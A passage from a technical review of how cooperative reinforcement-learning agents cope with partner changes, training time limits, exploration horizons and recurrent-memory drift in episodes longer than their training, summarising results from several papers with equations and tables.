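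Both mistakes matter more in longer episodes. A detector that raises one false alarm per 100 steps would raise, on average, half a false alarm in a 50-step episode and five in a 500-step episode, and those five would lose the agent 75 points. A detector that never raises the alarm avoids this loss, but if the partner changes at step 250 and the agent doesn't relearn on its own, the agent loses about 200 points by step 500. How sensitive the detector should be depends on how often partners change, which a designer may not know.

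Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured this trade-off in another version of the speaker-listener game. They changed the rewarded landmark after 20,000 training episodes and compared three detectors that monitored the reward per episode. These are the results from three runs:

| What the detector received | Delay in episodes | False alarms before the change |
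|---|---|---|
| Smoothed rewards | 104 | 298 |
| A measure of how much the smoothed rewards vary | 251 | 11 |
| Raw rewards | Missed the change in two of three runs | 0 |

The results were similar when the landmarks changed colour instead. The detectors monitored agents that were still learning, so some of the false alarms may have come from that learning. An agent with frozen weights might cause fewer. But even the fastest detector took about 100 episodes of 25 steps each to detect the change, which is far too slow for an agent that has to adapt within one episode.

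Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration*, tried a reset within an episode. Their agent, PACE, plays several short rounds of a cooking game with one partner and keeps a record of them all. (They call each round an episode.) Each partner handles only the ingredients of its favourite recipe, so the agent has to find out which recipe that is. PACE trained on five rounds per partner. In the test it played ten, and the partner changed after the fifth without warning. The agent cleared its record after any round i whose result R_i met the condition

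$$R_i < c\,\max_{j\le i} R_j + (1-c)\,\min_{j\le i} R_j$$

The agent clears its record whenever a result falls below the best so far if c = 1, and never clears it if c = 0. Ma and colleagues used c = 0.8.

PACE succeeded in 43.5 per cent of rounds when the partner changed, compared with 55.3 per cent when the partner stayed the same. If the agent had reset exactly when the partner changed, the ten rounds would have been equivalent to two ordinary runs of five, and it should have succeeded in about 55 per cent of them. Late and mistaken resets therefore seem to have reduced its success rate by about a fifth. The paper gives no result for PACE without resets, so it's unclear how much resetting helped.

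There is reason to think they did help, because PACE summarises its record by averaging over all rounds. If the partner changes after five rounds, the new partner accounts for half of the average after another five, but if the change comes after 50 rounds, this takes another 50. The network that takes the average as input may be able to react sooner, but the new partner's share grows more slowly the later the change comes.

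This kind of memory still works fairly well in longer episodes when the other player stays the same. Ma and colleagues also trained PACE to play a small poker game, against opponents rather than partners. They trained one version on 20 rounds per opponent and another on 150. In a 150-round test, the 20-round version won an average of 0.046 per round and the 150-round version won 0.053. Their averages over the first 100 rounds were 0.044 and 0.048, which implies about 0.050 and 0.063 for the last 50. The 20-round version therefore still played well at more than seven times its training length, but in the last 50 rounds it earned about a fifth less than the 150-round version. Ma and colleagues' explanation is that agents trained on few rounds spend too few of them learning how the opponent plays.

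### Is faster detection always better?

A recurrent network can be slow to detect a change even when it is trained to do so. In *Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation*, Naik, Kumar and colleagues (2026) simulated two robot arms at one table. The partner arm had four ways of behaving and switched from one to another once during a 200-step episode, for example from helping to blocking. A GRU network detected 33 per cent of the switches within three steps. The best method, which also compared the partner's predicted and actual movements, detected 86 per cent.

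The paper also claims that every method detected every switch within five steps, but in its own figures the GRU network took six or more steps in a quarter of cases.

In the 200-step episodes, detection seemed to reduce collisions after the switch, from 2.34 per episode to 1.11 on average. This advantage disappeared when Naik and colleagues ran episodes of 300 steps. Without detection, there were 2.4 collisions per episode, and the arms spent 5.0 steps dangerously close together. With the best detector, there were 2.6 collisions and 4.8 close steps. Another method detected 97 per cent of the switches, but it had 3.4 collisions and 13.4 close steps. The paper's conclusion still cites the benefit from the shorter episodes and doesn't discuss why it disappeared. At the least, a high detection rate doesn't guarantee that the agent responds well, so a test of late adaptation should measure the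 team's results after the change as well as whether the agent detects it.

### Keeping some doubt instead of resetting

An agent can also avoid the choice between keeping and discarding everything it knows. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, a 2025 paper on a cooking agent called TALENTS, uses a method known as fixed share. The agent has a list of N partner strategies, which it has learned from recorded games, and a probability w_i for each. After every observation it updates the probabilities as usual and then, in the simplest version of the method, mixes in a little doubt:

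$$w_i \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,w_i + \frac{\alpha}{N}$$

The small number α keeps every probability above α/N, so the agent never rules out any strategy. After a partner changed, the ideal observer described earlier needed as many contrary observations to recover as it had made before the change. With fixed share and α = 0.01, about seven are enough, whether the change comes after step 50 or step 500. The drawback is that the agent stays slightly unsure about partners who never change. The best α depends on how often partners change per step, so a designer can choose it without knowing when the episode will end.

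In an earlier paper on the same agent, *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), the researchers replaced the partner halfway through an episode with one that followed a different strategy. A version of TALENTS without this protection, which had a static belief, remained committed to the first partner's strategy, and its reward dropped noticeably in the second half.

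In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026), the agent assigned a probability to each combination of abilities its partner might have. When the partner's abilities changed after five tasks, the agent dropped its old estimate, and its new one came close to the partner's new abilities. By contrast, the method in *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) builds a profile of the other player's traits and assumes they are stable. When those traits changed at round 25 of a 50-round game, the profile was slow to change. In one of the two games, agents with profiles then chose the best action less reliably than agents without them.

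Transformer agents have no recurrent state to reset, but their record of past steps can still contain old information. *CooT* (2025) tested one in the cooking game by changing its partner after a few rounds. The agent needed 3.67 rounds on average, and never more than six, to reach the score it normally achieved with the new partner. It did much better than the transformer agents of Jing and colleagues, which barely adapted even to partners who stayed the same. But it had played only a few rounds with the old partner, and the experiment doesn't show how long it would need to adapt after several hundred.

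## What a time limit in training teaches an agent

An agent trained in 50-step episodes never experiences what its actions lead to after step 50. Whether it behaves sensibly after that depends partly on how the training algorithm treats the last step. Pardo and colleagues analyzed this for agents acting alone, and most of their analysis also applies to cooperation.

### Two returns and two learning targets

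The return is the discounted sum of all rewards still to come. In a task with no fixed end the sum has no last term. In a task that stops after T steps, the sum stops there too:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-1} R_{t+k}, \qquad G_{t:T} = \sum_{k=1}^{T-t} \gamma^{k-1} R_{t+k}$$

Take an agent that earns 1 point at every step, with γ = 0.99. Its unlimited return is always 100. Under a 50-step limit its return is 39.5 at the start, 9.6 with ten steps left and 1 just before the last step. So under a limit, the value of being in a state s depends on the remaining time as well as on s:

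$$v_\pi(s,\,T-t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,G_{t:T} \mid S_t = s\,\right]$$

Here π is the policy and 𝔼 is the average over everything that might happen when the agent follows it.

Many algorithms learn these values by comparing estimates one step apart. After a step that earned r and led to a new state s′, the algorithm moves its estimate for the old state towards a target y. If the time limit really belongs to the task, the target is

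$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{at every ending, including the time limit} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat{v}(s',\,T-t-1) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where v̂ is the current estimate. If the experimenter imposed the limit only for training, the target should be

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself has ended} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat{v}(s') & \text{otherwise, including at the time limit} \end{cases}$$

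With this target, the algorithm adds the estimated value of the last state when time runs out, as though the agent were going to continue from there. Pardo and colleagues call this partial-episode bootstrapping. (Bootstrapping means using one estimate to improve another.)

They describe the common mistake of treating the time limit as the end of a task that would really go on, while also giving the agent no clock. The learning target for the same state then sometimes includes future reward and sometimes doesn't, so the estimate settles somewhere in between. If the agent above spends all 50 steps in one state, the target includes the future in 49 of 50 updates, and the estimate settles where v = 1 + 0.98 × 0.99 × v, which gives about 34 instead of 100. This agent doesn't know when the end is coming, but it undervalues the future at every step.

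### An agent that counts to 50

Pardo and colleagues' simplest example is the Last Moment problem. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay and earn nothing or jump to state B and earn 1 point. It can never leave B, and it loses 1 point for every further step there. In a 50-step episode, the best plan is to stay in A for 49 steps and jump on the last one, earning 1 point in total. Only an agent that knows the time can do this. An agent without a clock does best by never jumping, and earns 0.

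If the first agent learned to count to 50 and then jump, in a 500-step episode it earns its point as before, then loses 450, ending at −449. The second agent earns 0 again. The agent that did better in training does far worse in the longer episode, and its reward up to step 50 doesn't show that this will happen.

Pardo and colleagues recommend giving the agent the remaining time. They note that if the limit never varies, elapsed time works just as well, and the agent could count the steps itself. In a 500-step episode, the two are no longer equivalent. An agent that learned to jump when one step remains would wait until step 500, provided its network can handle clock readings above 50. But nobody can tell an agent the remaining time in a job of unknown length. Elapsed time is always available, but relying on it causes the agent to fail in longer episodes.

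Something similar happened with the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. When it was trained in 300-step episodes with the remaining time as an input, it learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward just before the end to gain a little extra distance. Pardo and colleagues call this a "photo finish" and point out that the hopper would fall if the simulation went on. A hopper trained without that input did not learn to dive. Knowing the remaining time does help, however, if the task really lasts 300 steps. Pardo and colleagues found that this input significantly improved performance and stability across 19 standard control tasks.

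A deadline can also make an agent take risks. In another of their examples, a car is stuck in a queue nine places from its exit. Waiting is safe and moves the car forward half the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80 per cent of the time but has a 10 per cent chance of a crash, which ends the episode. The agent with a clock learned to overtake when time was short. A driver who always overtakes has a one-in-nine chance of crashing before gaining each place and reaches the exit only about 35 per cent of the time, so a driver with unlimited time should never overtake. An agent that learned to hurry towards the end of a 50-step episode could therefore start taking these risks at step 40 of a much longer one, where no deadline justifies them.

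### Short training episodes for tasks without an end

Short episodes are still useful in training because each reset puts the agent in a new situation. Partial-episode bootstrapping aims to keep this benefit without teaching the agent that the world ends at the limit. Pardo and colleagues show the difference on a small grid with goals worth 50 and 20 points in opposite corners. The agent loses 1 point per move, and training episodes last three steps. An agent trained to treat the limit as the end heads for the nearer goal. With bootstrapping, it learns to walk to the larger goal even from squares more than three steps away, because the value of the goal spreads backwards from square to square over many episodes and no single episode has to cover the whole route.

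Pardo and colleagues report that a hopper trained with bootstrapping on short episodes could hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. Their introduction gives the training limit as 200 steps, but their description of the experiment gives it as 300. Even at 300 steps, the test was more than 3,000 times as long as the training episodes, compared with ten times in Charakorn and colleagues' 500-step test. The hopper outperformed hoppers given standard training, which Pardo and colleagues also tried with a 1,000-step limit.

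In their third experiment, which is more like a job with many items, a ball pushes a cube to a target, earns a point, and then gets a new target somewhere else. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually long enough to reach one target. In the 1,000-step test, the agent trained with bootstrapping reached far more targets than the standard one, though Pardo and colleagues give the counts only as a plot. This is probably because an agent in standard training usually runs out of time between its first target and its second, so it learns that little of value comes after the first.

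Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, found a similar benefit with a different learning algorithm, averaged over ten runs per task. The benefit was clearest for two simulated animals whose episodes usually run to the time limit because they seldom or never end in a fall. Reda and colleagues write that researchers often overlook the choice of how to handle the time limit or leave it out of their papers, which makes it hard to tell what a published agent learned about the end of its episodes.

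Current software makes it easier to treat time limits correctly. The library by Towers and colleagues signals natural ends and time limits separately, so an algorithm can pick the right target for each. *rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast training routines, uses a value of zero after a natural end and an estimated value after a time limit. The programmer has to supply that estimate separately, because the next entry in the stored data belongs to a new episode. Researchers have also used the method with several agents. In *Fair collaborative vehicle routing* (2023), agents bargain over how to team up and divide the gains. The negotiation could in principle go on for ever, but training stops it after ten rounds. If the agents have not agreed by then, the program moves them to an imaginary eleventh round and adds its estimated value, so they don't learn to treat round ten as a deadline.

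Even with bootstrapping, the objective still includes a kind of ending, because the discount factor remains. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) restates a known result, that an endless task with discounting is equivalent to an undiscounted task that ends at a random time. With γ = 0.99, the equivalent task has a 1 per cent chance of ending after every step, so it lasts 100 steps on average. This is a reasonable model of a job whose end nobody can predict, but a poorer one of a job with 40 items, where the end gets closer with each item.

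The method also depends on a good estimate for the last state. The hopper's posture at step 200 is much like its posture at step 20, so the algorithm can learn what to expect after step 200 from what happens after step 20. If the agent's input includes the elapsed time, this no longer works. In 50-step episodes, the input "step 50" occurs only at the end, so there is no data on what follows it and the estimate is a guess. A recurrent state could cause the same problem if, after 50 steps of evidence, it is unlike any earlier state. The hopper had no memory and no partner to learn about, so its million steps are not evidence that an agent with a recurrent state would do equally well.

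### A steady reward can be a poor one

An agent can avoid all of these failures at the time limit and still do badly in a long episode, because the training horizon also determines how much exploration is worthwhile. Suppose an agent can do a job alone and earn 0.6 per step, or hand it over to an unfamiliar partner. With probability 0.3 the partner is competent and the pair earns 1 per step, and with probability 0.7 the partner is useless and the pair earns nothing. After one step with the partner, the agent can tell whether the partner is competent.

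Never handing over the job earns 0.6H in H steps. An agent that tries the partner once and then keeps the better arrangement expects

$$0.3\,H + 0.7 \times 0.6\,(H-1) = 0.72\,H - 0.42$$

This is larger than 0.6H only if H is greater than 3.5, so trying the partner pays from a horizon of four steps.

| Steps in the episode | Never try the partner | Try once, then keep the better arrangement |
|---|---|---|
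| 3 | 1.80 | 1.74 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 2.46 |
| 50 | 30.00 | 35.58 |
| 500 | 300.00 | 359.58 |

An agent trained perfectly on three-step episodes never tries the partner. Over 500 steps it always earns 300, while trying the partner would earn about 360 on average. The loss shows up only in the average over many partners, because in seven cases out of ten the partner is useless and the agent that never tries it comes out 0.6 points ahead.

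Training on 50 steps would be more than enough here, but other discoveries take longer to make up for the reward lost while searching. In the earlier example, where an agent earning 0.7 could reach 1.0 after a 20-step search, searching raises total reward only if the episode lasts at least 67 steps. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains the standard principle that an agent should explore more when it has longer to use what it learns.

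Cooperation can reduce the number of steps needed to make exploring worthwhile. *Multiplayer Bandit Learning, from Competition to Cooperation* (2019) analyses two players who share their winnings and choose between a slot-machine arm with known odds and one with unknown odds. It proves that the pair should explore in some cases where a single player should not. In the proof, one player acts as it would alone, while the other sticks with the known arm for two rounds and then copies its partner's previous move. With the numbers above, if two agents face the same two options and one tries the unknown option for both of them, exploring is worthwhile from three steps instead of four. This only works if the partner notices what the agent discovers, and an unfamiliar partner may not.

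### Do trained agents behave this way?

Lange and Sprekeler (*Learning Not to Learn*, 2020) ran the closest experiment to the safe-option example. They trained recurrent agents of the kind that Duan and Wang introduced, and varied how long each agent had with a new task. In a small maze, a low reward was always in the same place. A medium reward was in one of five places and a high reward in one of eleven, and the agent had to find them by walking into them. After each reward it went back to the start. Agents trained with short episodes kept walking to the low reward. With longer episodes they learned to search for the medium reward, and with even longer episodes they learned to search for the high reward.

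Lange and Sprekeler then tested these agents in episodes of other lengths. Reward per step fell as the gap between training and test length grew, whether the test was longer or shorter. They concluded that this can cause problems whenever an agent doesn't know how long it has. However, their agents also received a timestamp, so some of the drop in longer tests may have come from unfamiliar clock readings rather than too little exploration. The timestamp also allowed behaviour like the hopper's dive. When too little time remained to reach a distant reward they had already found, the agents switched to the nearby low one. This makes sense when the episode is about to end, but an agent that switches at the same step of a longer episode gives up the distant reward while it still has time to reach it.

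The change from not exploring to exploring was abrupt. In a simpler task, the agent chose between an arm that always gave a reward of 0 and a noisy arm that averaged −1 but was sometimes much better. Lange and Sprekeler calculated when exploring became worthwhile and trained 1,000 networks just past that point. Some explored, but others never tried the noisy arm, although all had the same task and horizon. A small difference in the training horizon, or just the random starting point, can therefore determine whether an agent explores at all.

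Long training episodes don't guarantee exploration either. Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, gave the same kind of agent 100 pulls on a slot machine with one arm that always paid 0.5. The other arms averaged 0, but the best of them was usually worth more than 0.5 per pull. Exploring was clearly worthwhile, yet in four of five training runs the agents only ever pulled the safe arm and earned exactly 50 points. The average over the five runs was 56.1, compared with 123.3 for a standard hand-designed algorithm. When the safe arm paid 0 instead, the agents explored and did well.

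Norman and Clune's explanation is that an untrained agent can't use what it finds. It doesn't reliably return to a good arm after discovering one, so exploring lowers its total reward. Training then teaches it to stop exploring before it has learned to benefit from it. The same could easily happen with partners, since handing over a job is worthwhile only if the agent can tell a competent partner from a useless one and choose accordingly.

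To address this, Norman and Clune train one policy to explore and another to exploit, then choose how many rounds to spend exploring after training. The combination earned 127.7 points. This approach might also help with longer episodes, because the designer can add exploratory rounds without retraining either policy. But the designer has to set the number of exploratory rounds in advance, which still requires knowing roughly how long the task will last. Norman and Clune suggest that future versions could learn when to switch from exploring to exploiting.

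There is also evidence that a short horizon doesn't always eliminate exploration. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025), agents played a three-armed slot machine over many rounds. One version received no credit in training for rewards in later rounds, but it still explored, with no appreciable loss of performance. If the arms look alike at the start, though, trying any of them doesn't lower the expected immediate reward. In the safe-option example, trying the partner lowers the expected reward at that step from 0.6 to 0.3, and an agent that gives no weight to later steps has no reason to do that.

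### When an agent can ignore the horizon

Training episodes don't always have to be as long as the real task. One reason is the turnpike theorem, which Piunovskiy (2021) sets out in *Turnpikes and Random Walk* for discounted tasks with finitely many states and actions. For each such task there is a number K\* such that, whenever more than K\* steps remain, every optimal action is also optimal in the same task with no time limit.

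The proof starts from the endless task, where the best action in each state beats every action that isn't optimal by at least some margin. As the number of remaining steps grows, the values in the limited task approach those in the endless one. Once they differ by less than half the margin, an action that isn't optimal in the endless task can't be the best one in the limited task.

With γ = 0.99, K\* is 3 in the safe-option example and 1 in the Last Moment problem, so a 50-step episode is long enough for an agent to learn the right long-run behaviour in either. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that K\* is below 50 in other tasks, and without discounting, the theorem needs a further condition and can fail. It also describes optimal behaviour for an agent that knows the remaining time. An agent whose clock was set by training treats the K\* steps just before step 50 as its last, even if the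 episode continues to step 500.

An agent can therefore safely ignore the horizon if the same situation has the same consequences at every step, it has nothing left to learn that would require giving up reward, and nothing in its input or memory indicates how much time has passed. Even then, its learned values must account for rewards after the time limit, unless its actions don't affect what happens later.

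Charakorn and colleagues' two games nearly meet all these conditions. Once the agent knows its partner's order or code, the action that scores now is the best one no matter how many steps remain. The agent doesn't have to give up reward to learn, because the untried lever is also the one most likely to score. Actions don't affect later steps, so it hardly matters which learning target the algorithm uses. The main doubt is about the clock, because the time step is the lever game's only observation. Theory therefore gives little reason to expect a collapse after step 50 in these games, and the stable curves roughly match its prediction.

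In other games, the time limit can still matter even when players share a reward. A shared reward removes the temptation for selfish players to exploit each other when they know the end is near, but two cooperative cooks still have to decide whether to start another soup. Suppose a soup takes 20 steps and training episodes last 600. Starting one at step 590 earns nothing, so an agent that can tell the time learns to stop cooking. If the kitchen stays open for 6,000 steps, the agent may stand idle for most of them. It could start neglecting dishwashing or restocking even earlier, because the benefits of those tasks come later.

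Taking the clock out of the input may not solve this, because a recurrent agent starts every episode with the same empty memory and can learn to count steps from there. Training episodes could instead end at random, with a 2 per cent chance after every step. The average length would still be 50 steps, but counting would no longer help the agent predict the end. However, the agent would still explore as if it had about 50 steps left, and only about one training episode in 24,000 would reach step 500.

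Another way is to limit how much of the past the agent can see. *OMGPT* (2025) tested a transformer trained on 100-step business decisions, such as how much stock to order when demand is unknown. In 200-step tests it received only the latest 100 steps, so its input never grew longer than in training. Its decisions stayed close to optimal after step 100, even in a version where it had to explore to learn what demand was. But the test was only twice as long as training, and an agent with this kind of window would lose anything it had learned about a partner more than 100 steps earlier, unless it had seen the same information again since.

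### Reaching farther than in training

A longer task often takes the agent farther as well as lasting more steps. In *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) asked when an agent trained to reach nearby goals can also reach distant ones. The key property is what they call planning invariance, which means that the agent takes the same action toward a distant goal as it would toward a suitable waypoint along the route.

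They prove that this is enough under certain assumptions. Suppose the agent acts optimally for every goal within some distance, and for a goal twice as far away, it always acts as it would if the halfway point were the goal. Then it acts optimally for those farther goals too. Repeating the argument extends this to four times the distance, then eight, and so on. The result requires good performance on nearby goals from every possible starting point. It doesn't cover situations that never came up in training, such as the mess that can build up in a kitchen or a partner's unfamiliar response to it.

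Learned agents only approximate this property. Myers and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot on goals up to 10 metres away and tested it on more distant ones. Some methods generalised better than others, but none perfectly. On a simpler navigation task, the best method kept about 80 per cent of its success rate each time the distance doubled, and several others kept about half. If those rates stayed constant, a tenfold increase in distance would leave the best method with about 48 per cent of its original success rate and the others with about 10 per cent. In *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025), success in mazes also fell for every method once the goal was beyond a certain distance.

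An alternative is to train on longer tasks. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) reports that this worked for language-model agents on multi-step workflows. A small model trained at horizon 4 failed on longer workflows when it saw the full state of the task, whereas models of three sizes trained at horizon 16 completed most workflows of that length. But models trained at horizon 16 on a compact description of the state failed in all three training runs when they received the full description, even though the workflows were no longer than those in training.

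Longer limits in training can also cause problems. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) compared fixed limits on the number of turns a language-model agent could take in training. Longer limits improved performance on a benchmark of complex tasks spread over several apps, but on another benchmark they hurt performance and made training unstable. Past a certain length, more turns brought no measurable gain in reward, while the compute needed for each training step kept rising in proportion to the number of turns. The method that did best on both benchmarks adjusted the limit during training.

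## What happens to recurrent memory past its training length

An agent can fail in a long episode even if the task and the partner stay the same. Everything it has learned about its partner is in its recurrent state, and the network learned to use that state in episodes that ended at step 50. If the state keeps changing after that, it can reach values that never occurred in training, and the network may no longer respond sensibly.

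The most detailed evidence comes from language models. Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, studied recurrent networks that read a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and predict the next. These networks can process texts of any length, but many get much worse at predicting once a text is longer than those they trained on.

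### A state that keeps changing

In its simplest form, the recurrence in these models is

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t^{\top} h_t$$

Here x_t is the input at position t, h_t is the state and y_t is the output. A_t determines how much of the old state carries over, B_t how the input affects the new state, and C_t how the output depends on the state. All three can vary with the input but not with the state, so the new state is always a linear function of the old one. The state normally starts at zero.

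A memory that holds a single number shows how recurrent memory can fail past its training length. Suppose the memory starts at 0, and at every step it keeps a fixed share a of its old value and the input adds 1, so that h_t = a h_{t−1} + 1. With a = 0.9, the value is 9.95 after 50 steps and never exceeds 10, so a network trained for 50 steps has seen nearly the whole range. With a = 0.99, the value is 39.5 after 50 steps and 99.3 after 500, so a network that learned to handle values up to about 40 must then handle values more than twice as large.

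Ruiz and Gu measure performance separately at each position in the text. Their measure is perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. At position t it is

$$\text{PPL}(t) = \exp\left(\mathbb{E}\left[-\log q(x_t \mid x_0, \ldots, x_{t-1})\right]\right)$$

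where q is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the average is over many texts. To decide whether a model generalises to a longer length T, they find its lowest perplexity within the training length and the position where it occurs. The model passes if its perplexity never rises above that value between there and T. This is the equivalent of plotting an agent's reward against time step, and it is strict, since a later improvement can't make up for a bad stretch.

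### What goes wrong in language models

Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 are two widely used recurrent designs. Ruiz and Gu tested published versions trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, and they also trained models of a third design, gated linear attention, on sequences of 512 tokens. Perplexity rose past the training length in all three designs. *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization* (2026) repeated the test on Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 and found a rise at every model size. Perplexity grew by orders of magnitude in both Mamba-1 models and in a Mamba-2 model with 780 million parameters.

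The failure was worse when the training sequences were shorter, and larger models needed longer sequences to avoid it. It also depended on how long training lasted. Ruiz and Gu tracked an 85-million-parameter Mamba-2 model trained on 1,024-token sequences. Early in training, the model could still handle longer texts. It began to fail on them only after about 13 billion tokens of training.

Charakorn and colleagues' agents also had a lot of practice at one length, 50 steps. They trained for 180,000 episodes (9 million steps) in the lever game and 600,000 episodes (30 million steps) in the speaker-listener game. These figures don't translate into tokens, but the agents could certainly have specialised in states that occur early in an episode.

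In a Mamba-2 model with 130 million parameters, the numbers in the state became more spread out past the training length. Their standard deviation was almost twice as large at position 8,192 as at position 2,048. The increase came from a few parts of the state, while most stayed about the same.

Ruiz and Gu also introduced a measure called Effective Remembrance, which shows how much the beginning of a text affects a prediction at the end. The model predicts the next token twice, once from the full text up to position T and once without the first t tokens. The measure is the distance between the two sets of probabilities:

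$$\text{EffRem}_T(t) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{w} \left| q(w \mid x_0, \ldots, x_T) - q(w \mid x_t, \ldots, x_T) \right|$$

The sum is over every token w in the vocabulary. A value of 0 means removing the beginning made no difference, and 1 means the two predictions have nothing in common. In the largest Mamba-2 model, with 1.3 billion parameters, removing even a few early tokens changed the prediction considerably, although in ordinary text the first few of 8,000 tokens should barely affect the next one. Ruiz and Gu conclude that such models rely too heavily on the earliest tokens because they have overfitted to the states that follow from starting at zero.

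The two predictions could also differ because the model has become erratic in general, without relying on the beginning of the text in particular. Removing only a few tokens leaves the text far longer than those in training, so both predictions come from unfamiliar states.

From these results, Ruiz and Gu propose the unexplored states hypothesis. It holds that a recurrent model fails on long sequences when its training covers only some of the states it would reach if it ran indefinitely, and lasts long enough for the model to fit those states too closely. This explains why training on short sequences and training for a long time both do harm. It also leads to the easily tested prediction that a model should learn to handle long texts from short ones if it starts each short text from the kind of state that a long text produces.

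### Four ways to start from a different state

Ruiz and Gu took the finished Mamba-2 models and trained them for another 100 steps, or about 0.02 per cent of their original training. They compared four starting states:

| Starting state in the extra training | 370 million parameters | 780 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Slightly better | Still fails | Still fails |
| Noise fitted to the model's own final states | Much better | Much better | Still fails |
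| The final state from another text | Works to 32,000 tokens | Works to 32,000 tokens | Works to 32,000 tokens |
| The final state from the previous part of the same text | Works to 32,000 tokens | Works to 32,000 tokens | Works to 32,000 tokens |

Fitted noise has the same average and spread as the model's real final states, but each number is drawn independently. The numbers in a real state depend on one another, which may be why fitted noise was not enough for the largest model. Ruiz and Gu call the third method state passing. They still started one sequence in ten from a zero state so that the models would not lose the ability to begin a text. The fourth method, truncated backpropagation through time, cuts a long text into pieces and carries the state from one piece to the next, but doesn't trace errors back across the cuts.

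The closer the starting states were to real ones, the better the models did, as the hypothesis predicts. State passing did about as well as truncated backpropagation even though it used unconnected texts, so the models didn't need to train on long texts. With 500 extra steps, about 0.1 per cent of the original training, these methods extended the usable length from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000.

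After state passing, some parts of the state had an even larger spread than before. But the model worked because the spread no longer changed much past the training length, so large numbers are not harmful in themselves.

A model could also achieve low perplexity by ignoring everything except the last 2,000 tokens, so Ruiz and Gu checked whether the repaired models could use distant information. A 780-million-parameter model trained to find a hidden number in 2,048-token texts, starting from fitted noise, found it every time in texts of 256,000 tokens. Copying was harder for small models, which learned on sequences of 50 to 100 characters and then had to copy 300. State passing raised the share of characters they copied correctly from 27 to 47 per cent.

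A related problem had already come up in reinforcement learning. Some agents learn from short segments of recorded play, so the training algorithm has to choose a recurrent state for the start of each segment. *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, by Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues, examines what happens when that state differs from the one the current network would have had. According to a summary by vitalab (2020), starting from zeros distorted the network's outputs more than starting from the state saved during play. The distortion was smaller by the end of the segment because the network had time to recover. The resulting agent scored four times as high as the previous best on a set of 57 Atari games.

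The same approach could help an agent that has to cooperate in long episodes, but the designer would have to decide whether to pair the saved state with the same partner or a different one. If the agent keeps the same partner and starts with the final state from an earlier episode, it can practise cooperating past step 50. If it gets a different partner, it practises adapting to a change, which may help with the slow adaptation to later partners in the speaker-listener game. But if the partner changed every 50 steps, the agent could learn to discard what it knew at those intervals. Mixing the two cases and varying episode length would avoid this.

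Ruiz and Gu faced a similar choice in the hidden-number task. They used fitted noise because a real final state comes just after the model has seen the number, which makes it a poor starting point for a new text.

### Why a small GRU network may do better

The agents in the 500-step test used GRUs, and Ruiz and Gu's recurrence does not describe them. They suspect that other recurrent designs behave in a similar way but leave this as a conjecture. GRUs differ in a way that matters here. In simplified notation, a GRU computes its new state as

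$$h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

where ⊙ means that the calculation is done separately for each number in the state. The gate z_t is always between 0 and 1, and the proposed new value h̃_t is always between −1 and 1. The new state is a weighted average of the old state and the proposed one. If it starts at zero, as it did for Charakorn and colleagues' agents, no number in it can ever leave the range from −1 to 1. Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini (2020), in *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks*, prove this for any sequence of inputs and for networks with several layers.

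This rules out unlimited growth, but a bounded state can still differ from any that occurred in training. For example, one of its numbers might reach 0.3 by step 50 and 0.9 by step 500. The agents' states consisted of 128 such numbers, and training can only have covered a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.

Unfamiliar inputs can also disrupt a bounded state. In the lever game, a raw step number far above 50 could push a gate close to 1, so that the unit keeps its old value and ignores new evidence, or close to 0, so that it loses its old value at every step.

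A second difference is that a GRU can correct small errors in its memory. In *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, Chung, Choi and Kim (2026) prove that linear recurrences of the kind Ruiz and Gu studied cannot do this if they store several distinct facts exactly. Suppose a single number stores "even" as 0 and "odd" as 1, and the next few inputs should leave both unchanged. The only straight-line rule that keeps 0 at 0 and 1 at 1 leaves every number unchanged, so an error of 0.1 stays at 0.1. The curved rule h → 3h² − 2h³ also keeps 0 and 1 fixed, but it reduces an error of 0.1 to 0.028 after one step and 0.002 after two.

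Without correction, small errors in memory can add up. If the right and wrong values are 1 apart and every step adds an error of 0.001 toward the wrong one, the error after 50 steps is 0.05, which is harmless. After 500 steps it is 0.5, halfway to the wrong value. Training on 50-step episodes would hardly reveal the problem.

Chung and colleagues trained a range of networks on sequences of up to 60 inputs and tested them on up to 1,000. One task was to keep a running total that goes back to 0 after 5, which is much like keeping one's place in a partner's repeating pattern. Another was to track the order of three objects as they change places. The results below give the longest test at which each network still got at least 90 per cent right, using the better of its one-layer and two-layer versions:

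| Network | Running total | Order of three objects |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba (linear) | 60 | Did not learn the task |
| Mamba-3 (linear) | 100 | 60 |
| Linear network with gates that depend only on the input | 400 | 1,000 |
| Simple nonlinear network | 1,000 | 1,000 |
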